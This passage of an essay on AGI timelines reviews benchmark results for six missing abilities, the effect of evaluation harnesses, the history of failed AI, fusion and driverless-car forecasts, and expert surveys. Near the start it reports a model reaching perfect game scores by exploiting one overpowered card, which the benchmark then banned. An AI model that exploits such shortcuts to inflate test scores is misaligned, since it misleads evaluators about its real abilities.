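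A high score doesn't prove learning. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists one researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Finding the trick was legitimate, but Epoch banned the card because it let Astra skip much of the strategy the test was meant to measure.

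EBR-bench tests whether notes can replace lasting changes to a model's weights, and so far they have helped a little. Auditors at Generality Labs found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. They suggested making the models reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability being tested, which seems right, since employees are expected to keep their own notes in order. More worryingly, the models improved little more over 18 games than over ten. Ten games take a person 20 to 40 hours, so the models nearly stopped improving after the equivalent of a working week or less.

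### Video

Learning a subject by watching a lecture is the easier of the two abilities that video tests measure. In January 2025 Kairui Hu and colleagues published Video-MMMU, a test with questions on 300 lecture videos. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 66 percent right, and people got 74 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 88 percent in November 2025. Hu and colleagues also asked some questions both before and after the video to measure how much watching helped. Watching closed a third of the gap between people's first score and a perfect one, but only about 16 percent of the gap for GPT-4o.

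The harder ability, the one Bouchard has in mind, is learning how the physical world works from raw video. Physics-IQ, which Saman Motamed and colleagues also published in January 2025, tests this with filmed scenes of things falling, colliding and flowing. A model sees the start of a scene and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on whether things move in the right place, at the right time and by the right amount. A score of 100 percent means the generated video matches the real film as closely as a second take of the same scene would.

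The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 percent. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic-looking videos but scored only 10 percent, so a video can look right while its physics is wrong. In April 2025, Sand AI's MAGI-1 reached 56 percent, a rapid improvement. These scores are too old to show where video models stand at the end of 2026.

### Reliability

Reliability requires a success rate well above 50 percent, so METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon. According to the pseudonymous commenter tdko, this horizon was 20 minutes for the best earlier models and 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours by early 2026. That is a large gain, even allowing for METR's change of tasks in between.

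METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, but METR's formula gives a rough estimate. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent, which makes b about 0.8. Extending the same curve puts the 99 percent horizon at roughly half a minute.

The calculation also shows how far reliability might lag behind planning. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If they do, and b stays the same, going from 50 to 99 percent success on tasks of a given length would take about eight doublings, or nearly two and a half years at the current pace. Reaching 99.9 percent would take twelve doublings, or more than three and a half years. So whether the two abilities arrive within three years of each other could depend on whether reliability is defined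 as 99 or 99.9 percent success.

A model's reliability can also be low either because its results vary on the same task or because some tasks are too hard for it. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Hassabis's complaint about inconsistency applies most directly to the mixed results. The tasks GPT-5 always failed were too hard for it, and checking its work more carefully might not have helped.

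In real work, the 80 percent horizon is far shorter. Naam calculates from figures the companies published this fall that it is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. Current models' estimated horizons on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR's experts lack the background knowledge of a company's own staff and so take longer on each task. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference, which leaves much of the gap unexplained.

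OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, so the task length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time is roughly a tenth of the length at which they succeed 50 percent of the time. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the ratio was almost a fifth. This suggests that in real work, shortening a task raises the chance of success less than it does on METR's tasks, and agents fail fairly often even at small jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a similar shortfall. In November, Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

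### The six abilities side by side

| Ability | Test | Earlier score | Latest score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range planning | METR's 50% horizon | 3 hours (August 2025) | About a work week (September 2026) | Rising steadily |
| Generalization | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) | Jumped |
| Learning from few examples | ARC-AGI-3, actions compared with people | Almost no games solved (March 2026) | 52% fewer than the median person (September 2026) | Jumped |
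| Learning on the job | EBR-bench, objectives gained from practice | About 0 of 21 (July 2026) | 2 to 5 of 21 (October 2026) | Little movement until the fall, now rising |
| Learning from video | Video-MMMU | 66% (January 2025) | 88% (November 2025) | Rising steadily |
| Reliability | METR's 80% horizon | 25 minutes (August 2025) | 4 hours (early 2026) | Rising steadily |

All six abilities are improving. In July, learning on the job would still have been the exception, and the evidence that it has begun to improve covers only a few months.

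The bunching test checks whether solution dates fall closer together than they would if the problems were independent. We have little data for it, because passing a test doesn't show that AI has the ability at human level in general. If we still count every test on which AI has outscored typical people, video lectures get a date in 2025, and generalization and learning from few examples get dates in 2026. But the last two dates come from the same games, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. If researchers solved two slow, independent problems in a decade, the dates would fall within three years of each other about half the time by chance.

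The timing of the gains suggests a common cause more strongly. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it doubled the record on ARC-AGI-3, played perfect games of Earthborne Rangers and beat the forecasts for answering without written reasoning. A common cause would produce rapid gains on such different tests. But this evidence is weakened by the fact that companies release improvements in batches, so a year of unrelated advances released in one model would also raise all these scores at once.

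New tests can also make gradual progress look sudden. People design them around what current models can't do, so scores start near zero. ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench both appeared in 2026, so any ability they measure can seem to have arrived that year even if it had been growing for years.

How sudden progress looks also depends on the difficulty of the test. According to Epoch AI, frontier models could barely beat the video game *Slay the Spire* a few months before October. By October, they won over 90 percent of games at the easiest setting and at most 20 percent at the hardest. Progress looks like a jump at the easiest setting, but the game is still mostly unsolved at the hardest.

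### Harnesses

Changing the harness can affect a score more than a new generation of models does. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 98 percent with an adapted one, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes older material when the conversation gets long. The Decoder explains that in July the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI blamed this for the model's 7.8 percent score and said the model beat Opus 5's 30.2 percent when it could keep its reasoning. Some of the ability behind the apparent jump between July and September may therefore have existed earlier.

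EBR-bench is sensitive in the same way. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher when its harness was allowed to summarize past play sooner, but the same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 12 points.

ARC Prize has a good reason to report results from the standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between companies. But the best result from any general-purpose harness is a better guide to when an ability arrived, since AGI only requires some complete system to have the ability. A harness that contained the solution to a particular game would not count.

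### Work that is hard to grade

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer scores them all, none involves other people or AI agents, few require using a limited resource carefully, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though with very different horizons. But METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it.

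*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

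These results matter for the feedback argument, which depends on AI both choosing research directions and pursuing them. They don't show a lack of progress in judgment, because METR has only just begun to measure it.

### Problems that grow as people solve them

Judgment wasn't on Bouchard's list of missing abilities. It became easier to see as a separate problem once models could do a week of well-defined work but still couldn't decide what was worth doing. Driverless cars had a similar history. In the US military research agency's 2004 desert race, no vehicle got further than about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and the problem looked suddenly solved. But city streets contained problems that the desert didn't, and the public couldn't hail a car without a driver until 2020, when Waymo opened its service in Phoenix.

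This has happened twice in the ARC-AGI series. Chollet published the first version in 2019, and five years later GPT-4o still scored only about 5 percent. In December 2024 a preview of o3 scored over 75 percent. But o3 scored only 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and its successors scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Each version ended with a jump in scores, but the series as a whole looks more like gradual progress, with each success exposing something the earlier test had left out.

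Each version of the test is being solved sooner after its launch. The first lasted five years, while the third went from launch to scores of nearly 100 percent on an adapted harness in under six months. That could mean that little of generalization remains to be discovered, or that nobody yet knows how to test the parts that remain. ARC Prize is now exploring how to measure open-ended innovation, for which there may be no right answer to check.

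## How earlier optimistic forecasts turned out

During earlier periods of fast progress, AI researchers became convinced that human-level AI was a decade or two away, and they were wrong. Promoters of fusion power and self-driving cars made similar mistakes. The details of these forecasts matter because people often misquote the famous ones, and because experts have sometimes been just as wrong about what couldn't be done.

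### The first AI forecasts

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, quotes their conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They set no date for this and predicted only that about ten scientists could make a significant advance on at least one problem, such as language or abstraction, in one summer. Even that was optimistic, because participants came and went, and the most impressive program there, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's logic theorem prover, was well under way before the workshop began.

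Simon made a bolder forecast in a 1957 talk. He said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, write music that critics admired and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. The theorem prediction took 39 years if the Robbins conjecture counts, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program solved in 1996. It took almost 70 years if the theorem has to be as famous as this year's result.

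In 1960 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many early forecasts and thinks people exaggerate this one. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with people face to face. But comparative advantage only determines who should do which job, and people would have it somewhere even if machines were better at everything. Simon's qualification therefore doesn't weaken his technical claim, which was wrong.

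The mathematician I. J. Good kept revising his forecast. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, then 16 years away. By 1970 he expected a machine that surpassed every human intellect around 1994, then 24 years away.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but the quote is probably not genuine. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter made errors elsewhere in the article, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and writing that the robot Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

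Simon and Minsky were wrong partly because many early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligence. Their programs also worked by trying possibilities, which multiply quickly. If each step of a plan offers ten choices, a five-step plan has 100,000 versions and a ten-step plan has ten billion, so success on small problems was weak evidence that a program could solve large ones.

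The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw much of this at the time. In a 1965 report for RAND, he argued that the field's methods would not extend to the kinds of thinking that people do without following rules. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but was impressed, and judged it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but elsewhere he made clear that he meant a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. The barrier he identified lasted until researchers changed their methods.

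### Two AI winters

Funding fell after the forecasts failed. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text or would be able to soon, and the US government canceled its translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's research council and stressed how quickly the possibilities a program must consider multiply. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. The US military's research agency also cut back around then. Many histories call this the first AI winter, though one of them describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

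The AI boom of the 1980s came from rule-based expert systems, one of which configured computer orders for the manufacturer DEC and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason from stored knowledge, hold conversations and translate. When it ended in the early 1990s, the project had built computers with hundreds of processors working in parallel, but nothing that could converse like a person. Its planners had relied on special hardware and on programs written in formal logic. Ordinary chips improved so fast that the special hardware lost its advantage, and nobody managed to write down enough rules to cover everyday knowledge.

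The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, where Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could lead to one. The market for AI hardware collapsed in 1987, and a second winter followed.

The second AI winter is weak evidence against forecasts of AGI because hardly anyone had made such forecasts. Muehlhauser reports that a literature search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on extrapolating the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The AI companies of the 1980s had promised useful products for narrow tasks, and those products disappointed investors.

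### Radiologists and self-driving cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. People often remember Hinton's remark as a forecast that radiologists would lose their jobs by 2021.

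Hinton's claim about performance has held up better than his career advice. Within a few years, programs matched specialists at spotting particular conditions in particular kinds of scan, and American regulators have approved hundreds of them. But a hospital would need many such programs to cover everything a radiologist looks for, and they often did worse on scans from other hospitals. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In 2025 Hinton said he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

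Forecasts for self-driving cars came mostly from the companies building them. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driver's license in four and a half years, and that his team was determined that he wouldn't need one. In 2016 Ford promised a car for ride services, without a steering wheel or pedals, by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

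Waymo, the successor to Google's project, opened its Phoenix service in 2020, so the technology arrived roughly on time in one place. It spread much more slowly than the companies had expected. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. As of late 2026, people can hail a robotaxi in parts of several American and Chinese cities. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, about as many trips as Uber handles worldwide in 15 minutes.

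The delay came largely from the difficulty of making the cars reliable. Even proving that a car is safe enough to drive itself takes a long time. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a company would have to drive its driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

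### Fusion power

Fusion has the longest record of missed dates. The table gives some of the best documented.

| Year | Forecast or plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, president of a UN conference on atomic energy: a method of controlled fusion within two decades | No working method by 1975 |
| 1976 | US energy research agency: a demonstration power plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget | Not built |
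| 1980 | US Congress: a demonstration plant around 2000 | Not built |
| 2006 | ITER, an international test reactor: first operation in 2016 | Now planned for 2034 |
| 2009 | National Ignition Facility in California: more energy from fusion than its lasers deliver, by 2012 | Achieved in December 2022 |

Bhabha in 1955 and Congress in 1980 each put fusion about 20 years away. The 1976 plan instead made the date depend on funding. It gave a different date for each of four budgets and no date for a fifth, in which spending stayed flat. Actual spending later fell below even that level, so nobody tested the plan's dates.

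Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, since ITER has had billions of dollars and is still 18 years late. The California result also shows how much work can remain after a scientific success. The fusion reaction released about 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant supplies electricity commercially yet. Still, 70 years of missed dates don't show that fusion is impossible, since it powers the Sun.

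### How often forecasts come true

Anecdotes can't show how often forecasters are right, but several researchers have scored large collections of forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI. Of the 62 by experts, 34 percent put it 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39 percent of those by non-experts. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 forecasts placed human-level AI within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan, which doesn't support the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death.

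Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not detectably improve forecasts. They plausibly explained that experts judge well when they get quick feedback on their guesses, whereas someone who predicts AGI for 2040 gets none for decades. However, the sample was narrow. About 70 percent of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, from a collection that grew out of the same search, came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

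The best-known test of forecasts about technology in general uses a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 as "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast, and they judged about 45 percent correct. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

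Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that they were hugely overconfident, even compared with untrained people answering quiz questions, who are right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure.

Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, while no other field did better than about 50 percent. Kay (1998) similarly observes in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who had projected the pace of the mid-1960s forward would have overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. George Wise's earlier study of 18 areas of technology, summarized in the textbook chapter *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, found hit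 rates ranging from 18 percent for housing to 78 percent for new materials, with a median of 45 percent.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest overall score. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a thriller, and asked ten senior army scientists to grade them from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65.

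*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found much lower success rates of 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones. Much of the gap between that 14 percent and Kott and Perconti's 76 percent probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length, so a device predicted in 1990 to appear in 2010 had to appear between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti required only that the device exist by the target date, so an arrival in 1995 would count as a success, and a working prototype anywhere in the world was enough.

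Mullins (2018) applied the 30 percent rule to 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. About 35 percent succeeded, and the rate hardly changed with how far ahead the forecasts were made. Forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those from expert opinion only 16 percent. The low rate for experts may not hold for expert forecasts in general, because 60 of the 61 in the sample came from a single 1964 RAND study.

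The rule also gave some odd results. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a 1975 forecast of which antennas would serve deep-space missions in 1985. The forecast was right, but Mullins marked it as a 13-year error because the antennas were already in place in 1972. Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Most old forecasts also lack a stated probability, so a 40 percent hit rate could mean that the forecasters were overconfident or that they were deliberately listing long shots.

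Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, and so did Mullins. This seems to contradict the usual picture of forecasters as optimists, but a dating error can be measured only after the event has happened. That excludes the most optimistic forecasts, which are of things that still don't exist, such as fusion power plants.

### When experts were too pessimistic

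On October 9, 1903, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take mathematicians and engineers one million to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. Wilbur Wright's inside knowledge hadn't helped him much, since he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterward. Enrico Fermi's team had a reactor running in Chicago nine years later.

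After Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. It took 19 years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take another ten years, and AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol less than two years later.

The pessimists were often right about the methods they knew. Rutherford was correct that firing particles at atoms one by one would always use more energy than it released. Trying out moves as chess programs did would not have been enough for Go, which has far too many possible positions. In both cases a new method removed the obstacle. Even correct pessimism about current methods is therefore a poor guide to dates, because nobody can say when a new method will appear.

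### Whose forecasts people remember

These examples are famous because they were so wrong. Few people repeat a sensible forecast that came true, or remember a skeptic who correctly dismissed an invention that never worked. Lists of failed optimists and failed pessimists can therefore both be accurate without showing which mistake is more common.

Optimists are also more likely to publish a date. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI papers gave no forecast, and that doubters may have had less reason to write one. The need for funding can increase this bias. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, recalled in 1982 that when funds were short, researchers had found themselves locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration". Garvey writes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) that insiders and developers also wrote most of the histories of the field.

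A 1972 survey shows how far the famous forecasts were from ordinary opinion. Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said longer. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer, 50 years, was further off than in almost all later surveys. It was also based on 63 people's answers, while the collection of published forecasts contained only 11 others from before 1980.

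The median date in the 1972 survey was 2022. AGI in the strict sense had not arrived by then, but ChatGPT came out that November, so the typical respondent was much closer than Simon or Minsky. The survey can't show what researchers believed in 1957, though, because by 1972 they had seen 15 years of slow progress and some had probably become more cautious.

### Choosing the reference class

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. The base rate for optimistic forecasts can be almost anything, depending on which reference class is chosen.

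| Reference class | Study | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of human-level AI whose date had passed by 2012 | Armstrong and Sotala | 0% (0 of 15) |
| Technology forecasts more than ten years ahead | Fye and colleagues | 14% |
| Expert opinion, ten years or more ahead | Mullins | 16% (10 of 61) |
| Technology forecasts, ten years or more ahead | Mullins | 37% (47 of 128) |
| Innovations "very likely" by 2000, all fields | Albright | about 45% |
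| The same list, computers and communication only | Albright | about 80% |
| Military information technology by 2020 | Kott and Perconti | 87% (average score) |

The first row is nearly useless as a hit rate, though it seems the most relevant. Until AGI exists, every forecast of it that comes due must fail. The same was true of forecasts of powered flight until December 1903. The years without AGI are evidence that the problem is hard, but the 15 failed forecasts add little to that evidence because they all failed for the same reason.

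The high rates at the bottom of the table also need careful interpretation. AGI is a computing technology, and forecasts about computing have done well. Albright suggested that this was because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did this for chess. In their 1995 textbook, they plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Simon, who had no such line to extend, had missed the same event by 30 years.

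Armstrong and Sotala make a related distinction between "grind", which takes work and money, and "insight", which needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well but insight very badly. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though they took the problem's age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close.

This distinction is more useful than a single base rate for AGI because the missing abilities fall on different sides of it. Long-range planning has a trend measured over several years, somewhat like the chess ratings, although METR's scale has no agreed point at which AI matches people at planning in general. Learning on the job has only a few months of scores, and researchers disagree about whether it needs a new method. Forecasts for it should be grouped with those for fusion or Go, where experts' predictions have been decades too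 early or too late.

### Late or never

A missed deadline doesn't show whether a technology is late or impossible. Some of the promises above have since come true, and others remain unfulfilled.

| Promise | Due | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Important theorem proved by computer | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 |
| Computers that converse in everyday language | early 1990s | about 2022 |
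| Fusion energy exceeding the laser energy used | 2012 | 2022 |
| Machines that can do any human work | 1980 | Not yet |
| Demonstration fusion power plant | about 2000 | Not yet |
| A million robotaxis | 2020 | Not yet |

Four of the seven predicted achievements arrived, 10 to 59 years late, and nobody has shown that any of the other three is impossible. The proportion means little because these are famous cases, but the length of the delays is informative. The chess champion and the conversing computer were each expected in about ten years and took about 40. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is off by the same factor of four, the wait will be eight to twelve years. Even that could be too short, because the factor comes only from predictions that eventually came true.

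Other evidence also suggests that forecasts often come true late. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, researchers eventually met and surpassed the overoptimistic forecasts of the same era for computer graphics, databases and scientific computing, while the AI methods of the time failed to deliver what Simon had promised. In the military study, 15 of the 81 forecasts scored below one half, but Kott and Perconti judged that at least six of those 15 concerned lines of research that were still active and promising. Fye and colleagues found that expert opinion produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods predicted dates better.

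Some promised technologies disappeared, usually because people stopped wanting them. The United States tested nuclear explosives for digging and gas extraction until the 1970s, then gave up because of radioactive fallout and cost. Kay wrote in 1998 that fully automated grocery stores were feasible but that shoppers didn't want them. Barriers in principle, like the one November's proof revealed for matrix multiplication, are rarer.

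## What experts and forecasters expect, and how they have scored

Several organizations now regularly ask hundreds of people the same questions about AI, so recent forecasts are easier to judge than Simon's or Minsky's. The typical researcher in these surveys expects AGI around the middle of the century, but several prominent people in the field expect it by about 2030.

### Every task or every job

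AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asked others when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

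Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. The forecast date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10 percent of the recipients replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents.

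| Survey | Even chance of every task | Even chance of every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The biggest change in the first column came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The gap between the columns is still 56 years, and AI Impacts doesn't fully understand why. One likely cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents gave dates for a few specific jobs, such as surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date.

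*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines another effect of wording in the 2023 data. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance that it would be reached by a given year. For every task, the first group's median answer put a 50 percent chance 20 years away. The second group's median was 30 percent at 20 years and reached 50 percent only at 40 years.

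Adamczewski merges all the versions into one estimate, with a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He advises against quoting a single year because the respondents disagree so much. For 2048, a quarter gave less than 1 percent and another quarter more than 60 percent.

A sizable minority expects automating every job to take a very long time. At least 15 percent of those who gave years said an even chance of it was 200 or more years away, and at least 15 percent of those who gave probabilities saw no chance of it within 50 years. A few people, probably meaning "never", wrote numbers so large that the mean answer was 784,000 years.

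The sample may also be unrepresentative. Sarma and colleagues warn that optimists about the field may be more likely to take part. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. Having too few of these researchers would push the forecast dates later.

Neither milestone is quite AGI, because "every task" includes physical work and the machines have to be cheaper than people. AGI requires neither, so respondents who thought this through should expect it no later than the 2042 date in the table.

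### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round from April and May 2026.

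The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This covers nearly all cognitive work. But a system could meet the definition while failing at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and those might be the ones that depend on months of learning.

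The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The widely quoted date of 2050 is therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives a rough overall probability of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts the 50 percent mark in the late 2050s. The remaining 20 percent covers both "after 2100" and "never".

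LEAP's questions are easy to misread, and the institute itself once misread one. It reported that experts gave a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance, but it had asked them what share of the panel would pick that scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality. An expert who was certain that 23 percent would pick the scenario would see no chance of a majority picking it. The institute corrected the wording after a blogger called titotal objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

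### Whether scaling is enough

For a 2025 report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* reports that 76 percent of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 475 people took part, 67 percent of them from universities and 53 percent from North America.

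The question behind the 76 percent covered all current approaches, though people often quote the figure as a verdict on language models. It is also not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since a researcher who thinks scaling will fail can still expect somebody to find the missing idea next year.

A small survey from October 2026 shows that some researchers hold both views. Cybernews, a news site, questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. About 22 percent said AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five. Only 4 percent said nobody could ever build it. Yet 52 percent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. So at least 18 percent must believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years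 away.

### Individual forecasts

Hassabis's forecasts for AGI moved later, then returned to roughly where they were in January 2025. He said then that it was three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. In December 2025 he said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide, and he gave the same range at Davos a month later. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, contrasts this range with Hassabis's statement in the spring that AGI would come in about 2030, give or take a year. In October Hassabis forecast two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029.

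Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with AI agents. He has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to get governments and economists to take AI more seriously, which is a reason to treat small changes in his dates with caution.

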